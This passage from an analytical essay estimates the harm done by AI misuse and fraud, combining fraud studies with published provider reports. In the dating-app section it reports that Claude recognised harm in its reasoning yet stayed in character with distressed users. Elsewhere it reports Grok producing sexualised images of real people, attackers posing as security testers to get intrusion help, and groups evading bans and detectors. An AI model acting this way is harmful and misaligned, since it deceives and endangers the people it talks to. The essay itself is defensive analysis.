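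Rank matters in a similar way. Ordinary employees stole a median of $50,000 over 8 months, while owners and executives stole a median of $475,000 over 23 months. At the same pace, an ordinary employee would have taken about $144,000 in 23 months, so most of the difference came from executives stealing faster. Seniority probably also helped them hide it for longer. Catching every fraud six months earlier would therefore save a lot of money in a few cases and fairly little in most.

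The sample is biased toward large frauds because ACFE asked each examiner to describe the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. A clerk who took $20 a week for six years would rarely appear in it. Leaving out long, small frauds like this makes the link between duration and loss look stronger than it is.

Of the organisations in the survey, 56% recovered none of their loss, 29% recovered part of it and 15% recovered all of it. So even for an ordinary theft by a known person, finding the fraud usually doesn't get all the money back.

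### Paying first and checking later

Banks can stop much familiar fraud if they check a payment before the money leaves. According to UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, its members prevented £1.45 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2024, while criminals stole £722 million. The banks therefore stopped about 67p of every pound that thieves tried to take without the customer's consent. Customers lost about another £451 million to scams that tricked them into making the payment themselves. The 67p figure excludes these scams, and the rental scam is one of them.

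The US government did nearly the opposite in 2020. Businesses were closing because of the Covid-19 pandemic, and Congress wanted money to reach them within weeks. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, ran the two largest business programmes. The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) used private lenders to provide about $800 billion in loans that borrowers often didn't have to repay. The Economic Injury Disaster Loan programme (EIDL) paid out about $385 billion directly. The SBA "lowered the guardrails" to get the money out faster, according to its inspector general.

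GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, traces when the main checks began.

| Programme | What happened at first | When the stronger check began |
|---|---|---|
| EIDL | Staff approved many applications in batches, with little or no individual review | After August 2020 |
| EIDL | The law barred the SBA from checking applicants' tax records | April 2021 |
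| EIDL | The SBA did not screen applicants against Do Not Pay, the Treasury's service for spotting ineligible recipients | April 2021 |
| PPP | The SBA looked only for duplicate applications before a lender made the loan | January 2021 |

By the time all the checks were running, the SBA had paid out about 55% of the EIDL money and approved 97% of the EIDL loans it would make. It had also approved about 66% of the PPP money.

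GAO warned in June 2020 that the SBA had no plan for dealing with fraud in PPP, but automated screening began seven months later, so ignorance of the risk doesn't explain the delay. In the terms used for AI misuse, much of the exposure window was response lag. The first round of PPP loans ended in August 2020, so having the checks ready in September instead of January would not have protected any more of that round's money.

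Estimates of how much was stolen vary widely. The SBA inspector general's *Report 23-09* (2023) puts potentially fraudulent payments at more than $200 billion, or at least 17% of the money in the two programmes. The SBA's *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), published the same month, puts likely fraud at $36 billion across these and two smaller programmes. The estimates differ partly because the inspector general counted payments with signs of fraud, whereas the SBA counted those that its staff still suspected, or expected to suspect, after a closer look. The SBA compares signs of fraud to alarms from an airport metal detector, which harmless objects often set off.

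The SBA supported its lower figure with EIDL repayment data, reasoning that people who steal a loan seldom pay it back. After allowing for honest businesses that had failed, it estimated that fraud might explain about $24 billion of the loans that would never receive a payment. The check is useful, but a careful thief could make one payment to avoid attention, and the agency was defending its own record.

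GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* estimates that fraud accounted for $100 billion to $135 billion in unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. The Department of Labor objected that the method "likely overestimates the level of fraud", according to Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023), but it didn't dispute that fraud had been rampant at the start.

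### What the missing checks cost

The SBA attributes 86% of its $36 billion in likely fraud to 2020. It gave out about $742 billion in that first wave of aid and $455 billion afterwards, so likely fraud fell from about 4.2% of the money to about 1.1%. At the second wave's rate, the first wave would have lost about $23 billion less. The checks may not explain the whole drop, since the later aid went to a narrower group of businesses, but the inspector general's wider definition of fraud would probably give a larger saving. The Pandemic Response Accountability Committee's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2025) estimates that vetting applicants beforehand could have prevented more than $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments.

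Low fraud rates in two newer SBA programmes can't by themselves establish how much upfront checks achieved. The programmes, one for restaurants and one for live venues, began in 2021 with checks already in place and had likely fraud rates of 0.75% and 0.33%. But the agency's own projection for PPP is only 0.9% ($7.4 billion out of $792 billion), even though most PPP money went out before the SBA was screening loans. Its EIDL figure is about 7%. Private lenders may have turned away many of the fraudsters who applied to PPP, while EIDL applicants dealt only with the SBA. Or the SBA may have missed a lot of PPP fraud.

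The new checks could be fooled. GAO describes someone who obtained $346,600 for a non-profit organisation in December 2021 using an invented profit-and-loss statement. The system flagged the application because it couldn't find the necessary tax records, but staff cleared the flags after talking to the applicant and receiving more documents. Some of the money went on a holiday and two vehicles. Flagging fraud helps only if the review that follows recognises it, and an AI provider that asks users it suspects to explain themselves will also hear some persuasive lies.

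Recovering the money was harder than protecting it would have been. By May 2023, states had recovered $1.2 billion in fraudulent unemployment payments, about 1% of GAO's estimate of the fraud. The Justice Department's last published total for seized or forfeited relief money, from April 2024, was just over $1.4 billion, according to Open the Books' *Feds Struggled to Claw Back Covid Fraud*. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026) still used that total in July 2026, against estimated fraud of about $300 billion across all relief programmes.

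The SBA gives a much higher figure, $30 billion for the business programmes alone. This includes voluntary repayments by borrowers and money banks returned, as well as police seizures, so it can't be compared directly with the Justice Department's total. Even if all of it had been stolen, it would be only about 15% of the inspector general's estimate.

This history is better evidence about what happens when known safeguards are dropped than about novel misuse. Lying about a business on a loan application is an old trick, and before the pandemic the SBA used tax records to catch it. Speed also mattered. The SBA says the country had lost 21 million private-sector jobs by May 2020, and a loan would have been of little use to a restaurant that had already closed. But an AI company under pressure to release a model faces a similar temptation to delay its familiar safeguards, and the American experience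 suggests that safeguards added later can easily arrive after most of the money has gone.

### When exposure brings in more attackers

The loss doesn't always fall once defenders have recognised an attack. Announcing the discovery can also teach other criminals how to do it.

The best-known measurement of this effect concerns zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before the public knows about it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records of files seen on 11 million computers for malicious ones that were circulating before anyone disclosed the flaw they exploited. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used this way, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, after which the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

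Even a much smaller increase would change the estimate of the total harm. If attackers use a secret flaw once a day for 312 days, and disclosure then multiplies the daily attacks by 100, the attacks after disclosure will outnumber the earlier ones in a little over three days. If half of the vulnerable computers are repaired immediately and the other half are still unrepaired a week later, 350 attacks would succeed in that week, more than in the ten months before.

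The 100,000 figure is the largest increase in the study, and the typical increase was presumably smaller. Bilge and Dumitraș could track only attacks that left an identifiable malicious file. Counting attacks may also exaggerate the change in harm, because a spy who knows of a secret software flaw may choose a few valuable targets, while imitators attack indiscriminately and often get little.

Later evidence suggests that imitators can start with little trouble. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, examined 41 flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023 after a repair was available. Attackers used 12% of them within a day of the repair's release, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A defender who needs a month to install a repair will therefore often be too late. The sample includes only flaws that attackers exploited, so the percentages don't show what share of all published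 flaws they use.

A company that hosts its own AI model can protect its whole service at once by changing a classifier, which is a large advantage over software makers, who have to wait for millions of customers to install an update. If the company fixes a flaw before publishing it, imitators who try the published method on that service should mostly fail. But if somebody posts a working jailbreak first, the company has no head start, and the response lag becomes the most harmful part of the window.

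Other companies whose models share the flaw need a private warning first, and the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would provide one. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a detailed public account of how to misuse the model remains useful to criminals as long as they keep their copies.

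## What recorded cases of AI misuse show

The published cases of AI misuse are much less precise than the phishing data, because an AI provider's logs seldom show who was harmed or when. However, there are now enough cases to compare.

Anthropic has published most of the detailed cases. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude to steal organisations' data and then demanded money to keep it private. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers a spying operation in which Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work, and which Anthropic attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's September 2026 report, the source of the token theft described earlier, adds dozens of cases. The best-documented case at another company began in December 2025, when users of X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress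 people in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates how many sexualized images Grok produced.

A dash in the table marks something the provider has not published.

| Case | Harm began | Provider recognised it | Access blocked | Known victims and damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins in Vietnam | – | After a nine-month campaign | – | Telecoms companies and government databases, apparently |
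| Extortion with stolen data | – | June 2025 | – | At least 17 organisations in a month; demands of $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more |
| Espionage run largely by AI | – | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | About 30 targets, a handful of them entered |
| Grok images | Late December 2025 | – | Partly, on 8 and 14 January 2026 | 1.8 million to 3 million sexualised images |
| Dating apps run by AI personas | – | – | – | At least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026; money lost – |
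| Political hacker using stolen keys | Spring 2026 | – | – | 14 of 42 targets entered during a month |
| Data thieves using one stolen key | – | – | – | About three weeks of further attacks, including on a French retail chain |
| Theft of login tokens | – | – | – | Over 2,100 sets from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours |
| Takeover of a company's cloud systems | – | – | – | Full control in about three hours |
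| Copying of Claude by Alibaba | May 2026 or earlier | – | – | Over 151 million exchanges by the end of July |

No row gives dates for both the first harmful use and its recognition, so the durations in the last column can't be read as detection lags. Anthropic counted the dating apps' users over two weeks, but those users may have been talking to the personas for months. Use of the stolen key ended after three weeks, possibly because Anthropic blocked it, its owner replaced it, or the thieves moved on.

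Even a widely reported case can be hard to date. In its August report, Anthropic dated the extortion to "just the last month", and The Japan Times (2025) repeated this. In November, however, Anthropic said it had identified the activity in June. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* dates the operation to July.

### How long the misuse ran

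In some cases, the dates at least limit how long the lag could have been. In the Vietnamese case, a Chinese hacker used Claude at nearly every stage of a nine-month campaign. A user in Britain was selling ransomware built with Claude by January 2025, and Anthropic reported banning him that August, so he may have had about seven months before the ban. A group of Russian freelancers began work on attack drones in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had stopped them by the end of August, so the lag was at most three and a half months.

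In one case, monitoring caught the attackers before any misuse took place. A North Korean group opened four accounts in October 2024, and Anthropic's automated checks banned two of them before anybody had typed a prompt. The group abandoned the others. It had used internet addresses that security researchers had already linked to it, so Anthropic's systems were recognising a known attacker. By contrast, Anthropic found the Vietnamese campaign when an investigator went looking, which it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", and built detectors for that kind of activity afterwards. This difference is consistent with the fraud evidence, though two cases don't establish a pattern.

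Outsiders often gave the first warning. Public reporting led Anthropic to North Koreans who were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities. A tip from a group that investigates Russian mercenaries exposed a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI exposed one in Kenya. Tips also reveal more cases of workplace fraud than any other detection method. But Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, found a Russian-speaking malware developer without outside help, which is some evidence that such tools can detect real criminals.

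Misuse can continue for weeks and still do little harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites, and on 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so at least eleven weeks passed between those articles and the ban. The network published 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but hardly any real people responded to them.

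The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that most of the influence campaigns in the report did equally badly. The main exceptions were operations that already had an audience, such as Russian state broadcasters. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write posts and automate posting them on several social networks. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, the campaign against American data centres and tariffs "achieved basically nothing". In the loss formula, such campaigns have a long T and an r close to zero. A provider that detected propaganda after one month instead of three would probably prevent very little harm.

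### Break-ins that take hours, campaigns that take weeks

The hacking cases have much higher harm rates. In the espionage campaign, Claude typically took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target and get in, and two to six hours to copy and sort a database. The human operators spent a few minutes approving each stage. The criminal group behind the token theft broke into one software company and began taking data in bulk within hours. When the Russian-speaking developer had Claude write malware, copies appeared within two hours on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking.

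No investigator could have confirmed the misuse in time to help those victims, but the attackers went on to others. The extortionist hit at least 17 organisations in a month and the political hacker at least 14, so each entered a new one about every two days. If Anthropic had recognised and blocked the extortion campaign after a week, and the victims were evenly spaced, about four organisations would have been hit instead of 17. The campaign was steady misuse made up of separate bursts, one for each break-in, so detect-then-block could have prevented most of its harm.

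Counting break-ins can also miss most of the damage. One of the criminals broke into a single software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another took data from thousands of organisations through one supplier. As with phishing, a few attacks probably account for a large share of the victims. An AI provider that stops a campaign after four break-ins may be too late if one of them was at a company that holds data for many others.

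The money lost is mostly unknown. If all 17 extortion victims received a demand in the usual range, the criminal asked for between $1.3 million and $8.5 million in total, but Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid. That total also leaves out what a hospital or church spends on repairing its systems and warning the people whose records were stolen. In the espionage case, Claude's reported successes included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as secret discoveries, so the spies had to check everything.

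Anthropic took ten days after detecting that campaign to work out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and warning the targets. An account that survived until the tenth day would have had time to copy 40 databases at six hours each. There is no evidence that any did, but a careful investigation can give an attacker working at this speed time to do much more harm. A provider could suspend suspicious accounts before investigating, but this would sometimes cut off legitimate security testers, which is what the spies had told Claude they were.

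### A scam that looked like a companion app

The dating-app case is much closer to the rental scam. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. About three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas, and users bought in-app coins to keep talking to them. The studio also hired real people to appear on video calls and follow users on social media to reassure anyone who was suspicious. Over two weeks, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas and about 2.36 million messages from Claude, or roughly 94 for each of 25,000 users.

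The instructions given to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, including when users mentioned serious illness or acute distress. As in the rental scam, the suspicious pattern was in the network as a whole, where thousands of romantic personas apparently worked for one studio.

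A daily harm rate can't be calculated from these numbers, because the 25,000 includes people who had joined before the two weeks began, and some of the 25,000 may never have bought a coin. Anthropic would need records from the app stores or payment companies to estimate the loss.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. People used ChatGPT to write some of the messages, and an automated chatbot wrote others. Romance scams are much older than AI, so a provider that sees only the messages will struggle to estimate how many victims the scammers would have reached without a model.

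### Grok: public from the first day

Grok posted its images publicly, so people could find them without a sophisticated detector. For *Grok Unleashed*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud examined 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

On 31 December Elon Musk, whose company owns X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. On 8 January X limited image generation on its platform to paying users, but the separate Grok app was still free to use the next day, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports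 that X announced a second set of restrictions on 14 January to stop Grok undressing real people.

There are two estimates of the damage.

| | *New York Times* | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | 20,000, chosen at random from 29 December to 8 January |
| Counted as sexualised | Images of women only | Images of men, women or children |
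| Share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3 million |

The center is a British non-profit that studies online hate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the figures needed to check its total. The center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images in its sample as sexualised and scaled this up to all 4.6 million that Grok made in the period, which gives about 3 million. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* ends the period on 9 January instead of 8 January, but it is about eleven days either way.

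The center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain, because it is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture could widen that range. The center also counted people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Neither estimate is a count of victims, because neither involved checking whether the people shown were real or had consented. But even the lower estimate is enormous. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

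Nearly all of the delay here was response lag. X hasn't said when its staff recognised the problem, but the pictures were on its own site, and women were publicly asking for them to be removed. Like the officials who ran the pandemic loans, X had the information it needed well before it acted on it. About 200,000 more sexualised images appeared with each day of delay, by the *Times*' estimate.

Grok kept producing sexualized images after the restrictions. A few days after the second one, Desmarais (2026) reported a think tank's finding that most of the user-generated Grok content it had analysed in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. Conger and colleagues found that the public account mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the app and website still made sexual images in private. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok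 at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test in which nine reporters got such images from the chatbot even after saying that the subjects had not consented. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* confirms that the flood of public images had ended by then. That matters because a picture posted to millions of people does more damage than one its maker keeps. But outsiders can't count private images, so nobody outside the company knows how much of the misuse the restrictions stopped and how much they only moved out of public view.

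### Copying a model through mass queries

AI companies can train a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. They often do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors secretly do it to Claude using fake accounts and stolen payment cards. Unlike in the other cases, the main victim is the provider, though people whose cards or access keys are stolen lose money too. Anthropic also argues that a copy will lack Claude's safeguards and so be easier to misuse.

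Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of making more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report named seven companies, including those three.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
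| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

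If the figures are comparable, bans and public exposure did not discourage DeepSeek. At its July rate, it would have needed only about four hours to make all the exchanges Anthropic attributed to it in February. Some of the rise could be due to better detection, and some of the July traffic came from DeepSeek's own customers, whose requests it was quietly passing to Claude. All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the figures look because it used its February disclosure to argue for export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese government has rejected similar claims by American intelligence agencies.

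Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic hasn't said when it cut MiniMax off. Some of the response lag may have been deliberate, to let Anthropic study the campaign.

Stopping a campaign late probably achieves less here than in the rental scam. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a copier could gain a lot from fewer exchanges than these companies collected. A blocked copier keeps the answers it already has, so if the copy learns most of what it will learn from the first few million, a block after 100 million prevents rather little.

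### Whether blocked users stay blocked

After a ban, Alibaba moved its traffic from one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to a second. This was easy because resellers offer access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell it, and keep large stocks of accounts for the purpose. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one Anthropic banned. Another, whose customers included virologists, was back within days of its ban in May 2026 and later used new identities.

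Some people and groups return after an AI company acts against them. A man in Bangladesh who produced fake political news went through 29 accounts, and Anthropic expects him to try again. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that the company had dealt with before.

How much a ban achieves depends on how fast the provider catches the user each time, as well as on how fast he returns. Suppose he is active for w days before each ban and away for b days after it. The share of the time he is active is

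w / (w + b)

If the rental scammers operate for nine days before each ban and need three days to get back in, they are active 75% of the time, and the bans prevent only a quarter of the harm. If Anthropic then recognises them after one day each time they return, they are active only 25% of the time. Bans that keep scammers out for only three days can therefore prevent much of the harm, provided that the provider remembers the pattern. Anthropic also asks some suspicious users to prove who they are, which should increase the time scammers need to get back in.

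Stolen keys complicate this because the misuse appears under a legitimate customer's name. The political hacker relied on them for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners. The criminals who stole login tokens switched to their victims' keys as soon as they found any. If a provider blocks a stolen key to stop the thief, it also cuts off an innocent business. Thieves with many keys can carry on after losing one, and stopping them depends partly on the owners, who have to replace keys they may not know were stolen.

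Other users move to another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model for suggested replies and a third model for pictures. The safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's best-protected general model, led Zhipu to give up trying to copy its hacking abilities, but Zhipu then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival American model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

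Sharing information helps companies catch people who move between their services. Anthropic learned of the Kenyan propagandist because OpenAI had noticed him returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI could not have stopped him from using Claude, and Anthropic might not have noticed him on its own. Sharing information doesn't help in the same way with open-weight models, which have no provider to receive a tip.

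Sometimes the ban comes after the user already has what he needs. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build software that let the state intelligence service monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned him, but the system runs on the service's own computers with a local model, so the ban didn't affect it. Anthropic blocked the North Korean group before it could send Claude a prompt, but this didn't protect the more than 140 victims the group has since compromised by other means.

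Some attackers have also automated their recovery from being caught. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group, apparently the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, whose AI agents checked whether security products had begun to detect the group's malware and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. The same formula applies. Suppose, hypothetically, that security companies need two days to detect each version. If the group's programmers need a week to replace it, the malware works 22% of the time. If agents replace it in two hours, it works 96% of the time. Anthropic says only that such attackers could "in theory" outrun defenders. But when rebuilding takes almost no time, defenders gain little from detecting each version a bit sooner. They gain more from measures that don't depend on recognising the malware, or from cutting off the attackers' access to the AI that rebuilds it.

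No published figure gives the share of banned users who return, and an estimate based on the known cases could be too high or too low. Providers write about persistent and well-funded attackers, who are more likely to return than casual users. But a user who returns unrecognised looks in the records like one who has given up.

### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They classified each user's requests using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the threat the user poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact.

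The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The typical account used 16 techniques in both periods, so the rise was not simply due to users becoming more versatile. Users asked for somewhat less help writing malware and phishing messages, and more help with work inside networks they had already entered, such as finding accounts and extracting data.

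Two-thirds of the accounts (560 of 832) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a sign of high risk. Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The Chinese espionage group scored 100 while using about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built a system in which Claude carried out one stage after another with little supervision. A detector that counts suspicious techniques would therefore have ranked it among much less dangerous accounts.

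Guru and colleagues infer that attackers are moving towards more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could in principle explain all of it. For every low-risk account, there were about 0.5 higher-risk ones in the first half and about 1.3 in the second. With an unchanged mix of users, the higher-risk share would still have risen from 33% to 56% if investigators had become two and a half times better at finding higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones. That improvement seems large for six months, but not impossible for a young team that was building new detectors throughout the year.

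The accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic banned. The researchers chose the ones with enough detail to classify, and a long intrusion leaves more detail than a single request for a password stealer. This would matter less if the choice worked the same way in both halves, but the study can't rule out a change. The score doesn't measure harm done, either. It gives points for dangerous work even if there is no known victim, because it is meant to help investigators decide what to look at first. The rise is a good reason for Anthropic to worry more about live intrusions, but it doesn't mean that losses rose by the same proportion.

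### What providers leave out

The notable cases that Anthropic chose to publish in 2026 were probably more harmful, or at least more ingenious, than most misuse. The public knows more about misuse of Claude than of most other models largely because Anthropic publishes more, and a company that looked for misuse less carefully would find fewer cases to report. Comparing providers by their number of published cases would therefore make the more open ones look worse.

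The published cases leave out misuse that nobody detected, so any estimate of the total loss has to allow for it. Undetected cases probably differ from the published ones. The sustained scale of the espionage group's activity exposed it, and huge numbers of similar requests exposed the copying campaigns. A careful user who asks for a little help now and then gives a provider far less to notice, whether or not he is doing harm.

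Providers also see different parts of the same operation. Anthropic often finds a propaganda campaign while the people running it are still preparing it, but can't follow it once they publish. A social network usually sees only what happens after publication. The payments company could measure both when the phishing misuse started and how much harm it did, but neither Anthropic nor a social network can do that for a propaganda campaign.

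Providers could fairly easily supply better dates. For each case, they could give the dates when misuse first appeared in their logs, when an investigator confirmed it, and when a block stopped it. Attackers might learn roughly how long they can expect to continue before being blocked, but providers could avoid most of that risk by publishing only the distribution of delays across many cases. Even the distribution would give people outside the companies more information than they have now.

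## Estimating the loss from fraud and AI evidence together

Providers haven't published those dates, so an estimate of the first-wave loss has to combine a few harm rates from Anthropic's cases with exposure windows from the fraud studies. The results are rough, but anyone who doubts an assumption can replace it and redo the calculation.

### A steady scam

The dating apps give the best estimate of the harm rate for steady misuse. Anthropic counted at least 25,000 people talking to the apps' AI personas over two weeks, or roughly 1,800 a day. The fraud evidence suggests three windows to try: one day, about the length of an average phishing attack; ten days, by which time Worldline has blocked most defrauded cards; and 12 months, the median duration of workplace fraud in ACFE's survey.

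| Exposure window | People reached if each day's 1,800 are new | If the average user stays two weeks | If the average user stays two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,800 | 900 | 340 |
| 10 days | 18,000 | 9,000 | 3,400 |
| 12 months | 650,000 | 330,000 | 120,000 |

The first set of figures is almost certainly too high, because some of the 25,000 had joined before the count began. Suppose a new people arrive each day and each stays for s days. Over two weeks, Anthropic would see the a × s people who were already there and another a × 14 who arrived, so

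a = 25,000 / (14 + s)

With an average stay of two weeks, the estimate is about 900 newcomers a day instead of 1,800. The apps ran for at least two weeks, so the first two rows show what faster detection might have achieved.

The 12-month row has a further problem, which is that the supply of victims runs out. Suppose only M people would ever respond to such an app, and the number of newcomers falls in proportion to how many are left. If the apps start by reaching r people a day, the total after T days is

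M × (1 − e^(−rT/M))

With M at 200,000 and r at 1,800, the apps reach about 17,000 people in ten days and 190,000 in a year. Running out of victims barely changes the ten-day estimate, but it makes the 12-month estimate about 70% lower than it would otherwise be.

An app store or payment company may close the operation before the AI provider acts. If that took 90 days on average, with the same chance each day, about 160,000 people would be exposed even if the provider took a year. However, the studio made its apps behave differently while Apple or Google was reviewing them, and it altered the code of more than 20 variants so that reviewers wouldn't connect them.

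Not everyone who was reached lost money, and Anthropic doesn't report the total loss, so the loss per person has to be estimated from other sources. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 626 romance and similar confidence scams involving AI, with an average loss of about $30,000. If 1% of 18,000 people lost that much, the total would be $5.4 million. If 5% spent $50 each on in-app coins, it would be $45,000. These guesses differ by a factor of 120, which is more than the difference between a one-day and a ten-day window, so records from a payment company would improve the estimate more than a more precise date would.

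### Thefts that take hours

In the 34-hour theft of login tokens, about 70% of the loss would occur within a one-day window if the attacker worked at an even pace, and all of it would occur within a two-day window. The three-hour takeover of a company's cloud systems would end well before either window closed. A provider that slow can do little except reduce the number of later victims.

If an attacker enters a new organisation every s days, the number hit within a window of T days is about

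1 + T/s

rounded down. The extortionist hit 17 organisations in a month, so s is about 1.8 days. That gives one victim in a one-day window, six in ten days and about 200 in 12 months. The last number again assumes that nothing else stops the attacker, which is doubtful for someone who keeps sending ransom demands to new victims.

The formula gives every break-in equal weight. Suppose one of the 17 organisations had been a software provider holding data for 200 customers, like the one in another of Anthropic's cases. If the attacker chose victims in random order, the provider would have a 35% chance of being among the first six.

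### When one success is enough

For single-event misuse, the expected loss depends mainly on whether anyone succeeds at all. If n people try in a year and each has a chance q of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With 20 attempts a year and a 1% chance of success each, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 18%. If a success did $10 billion of damage, the expected loss from the first success would be $1.8 billion a year. This calculation doesn't include the exposure window.

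If the provider blocks the method immediately and completely after the first success, the average number of successes falls from 0.20 to 0.18 a year, preventing only about 9% of the expected harm. Halving each person's chance of success would prevent about half.

Nobody knows q. If it is 0.01% rather than 1%, the expected loss is $20 million rather than $1.8 billion. The absence of disasters so far does little to narrow this range, because even if 100 people had tried and all had failed, q could still be as high as 3%.

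The number of attempts is also unknown. Anthropic describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development, but it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, but most were ordinary civilian science, so counting them all as attempts would greatly overstate the number.

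### Official totals as a check

In its latest annual figures, which cover 2025, the FBI counted AI separately for the first time. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses reported to the bureau. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that $893 million.

These figures make the most alarming version of the dating-app estimate hard to believe. If the apps had reached 650,000 people and 1% had lost $30,000 each, the total would be $195 million, ten times the $19 million that victims of AI-related romance scams reported to the FBI. The $19 million is probably too low, because many victims wouldn't have known about the AI and about 40% of the AI-related complaints aren't listed under any type of crime. But losses from romance scams of every kind came to $929 million, and one studio is unlikely to have caused a fifth of that. The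 apps probably either reached far fewer people or took far less money from them.

The FBI's total is a poor check on estimates of small losses. The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, and someone who wasted $50 on coins is unlikely to report it to the FBI.

The total also leaves out victims who don't complain and those who complain without realising that the scammer used AI. The FBI sees evidence of the second group in the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion that people lost to investment scams overall. Some of that gap must come from scams that didn't involve AI, but the bureau can't tell how much. Some complainants may also have blamed AI for messages that a person wrote.

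Estimates of the first group vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimates for cryptocurrency fraud and for all online crime are also about seven times the reported losses, as was the total in the report's earlier edition, *The Scam Economy* (2026). The similar ratios imply that victims of AI scams report their losses about as often as other victims do, which nobody has established. The AI estimate also doesn't account for people who didn't notice the AI.

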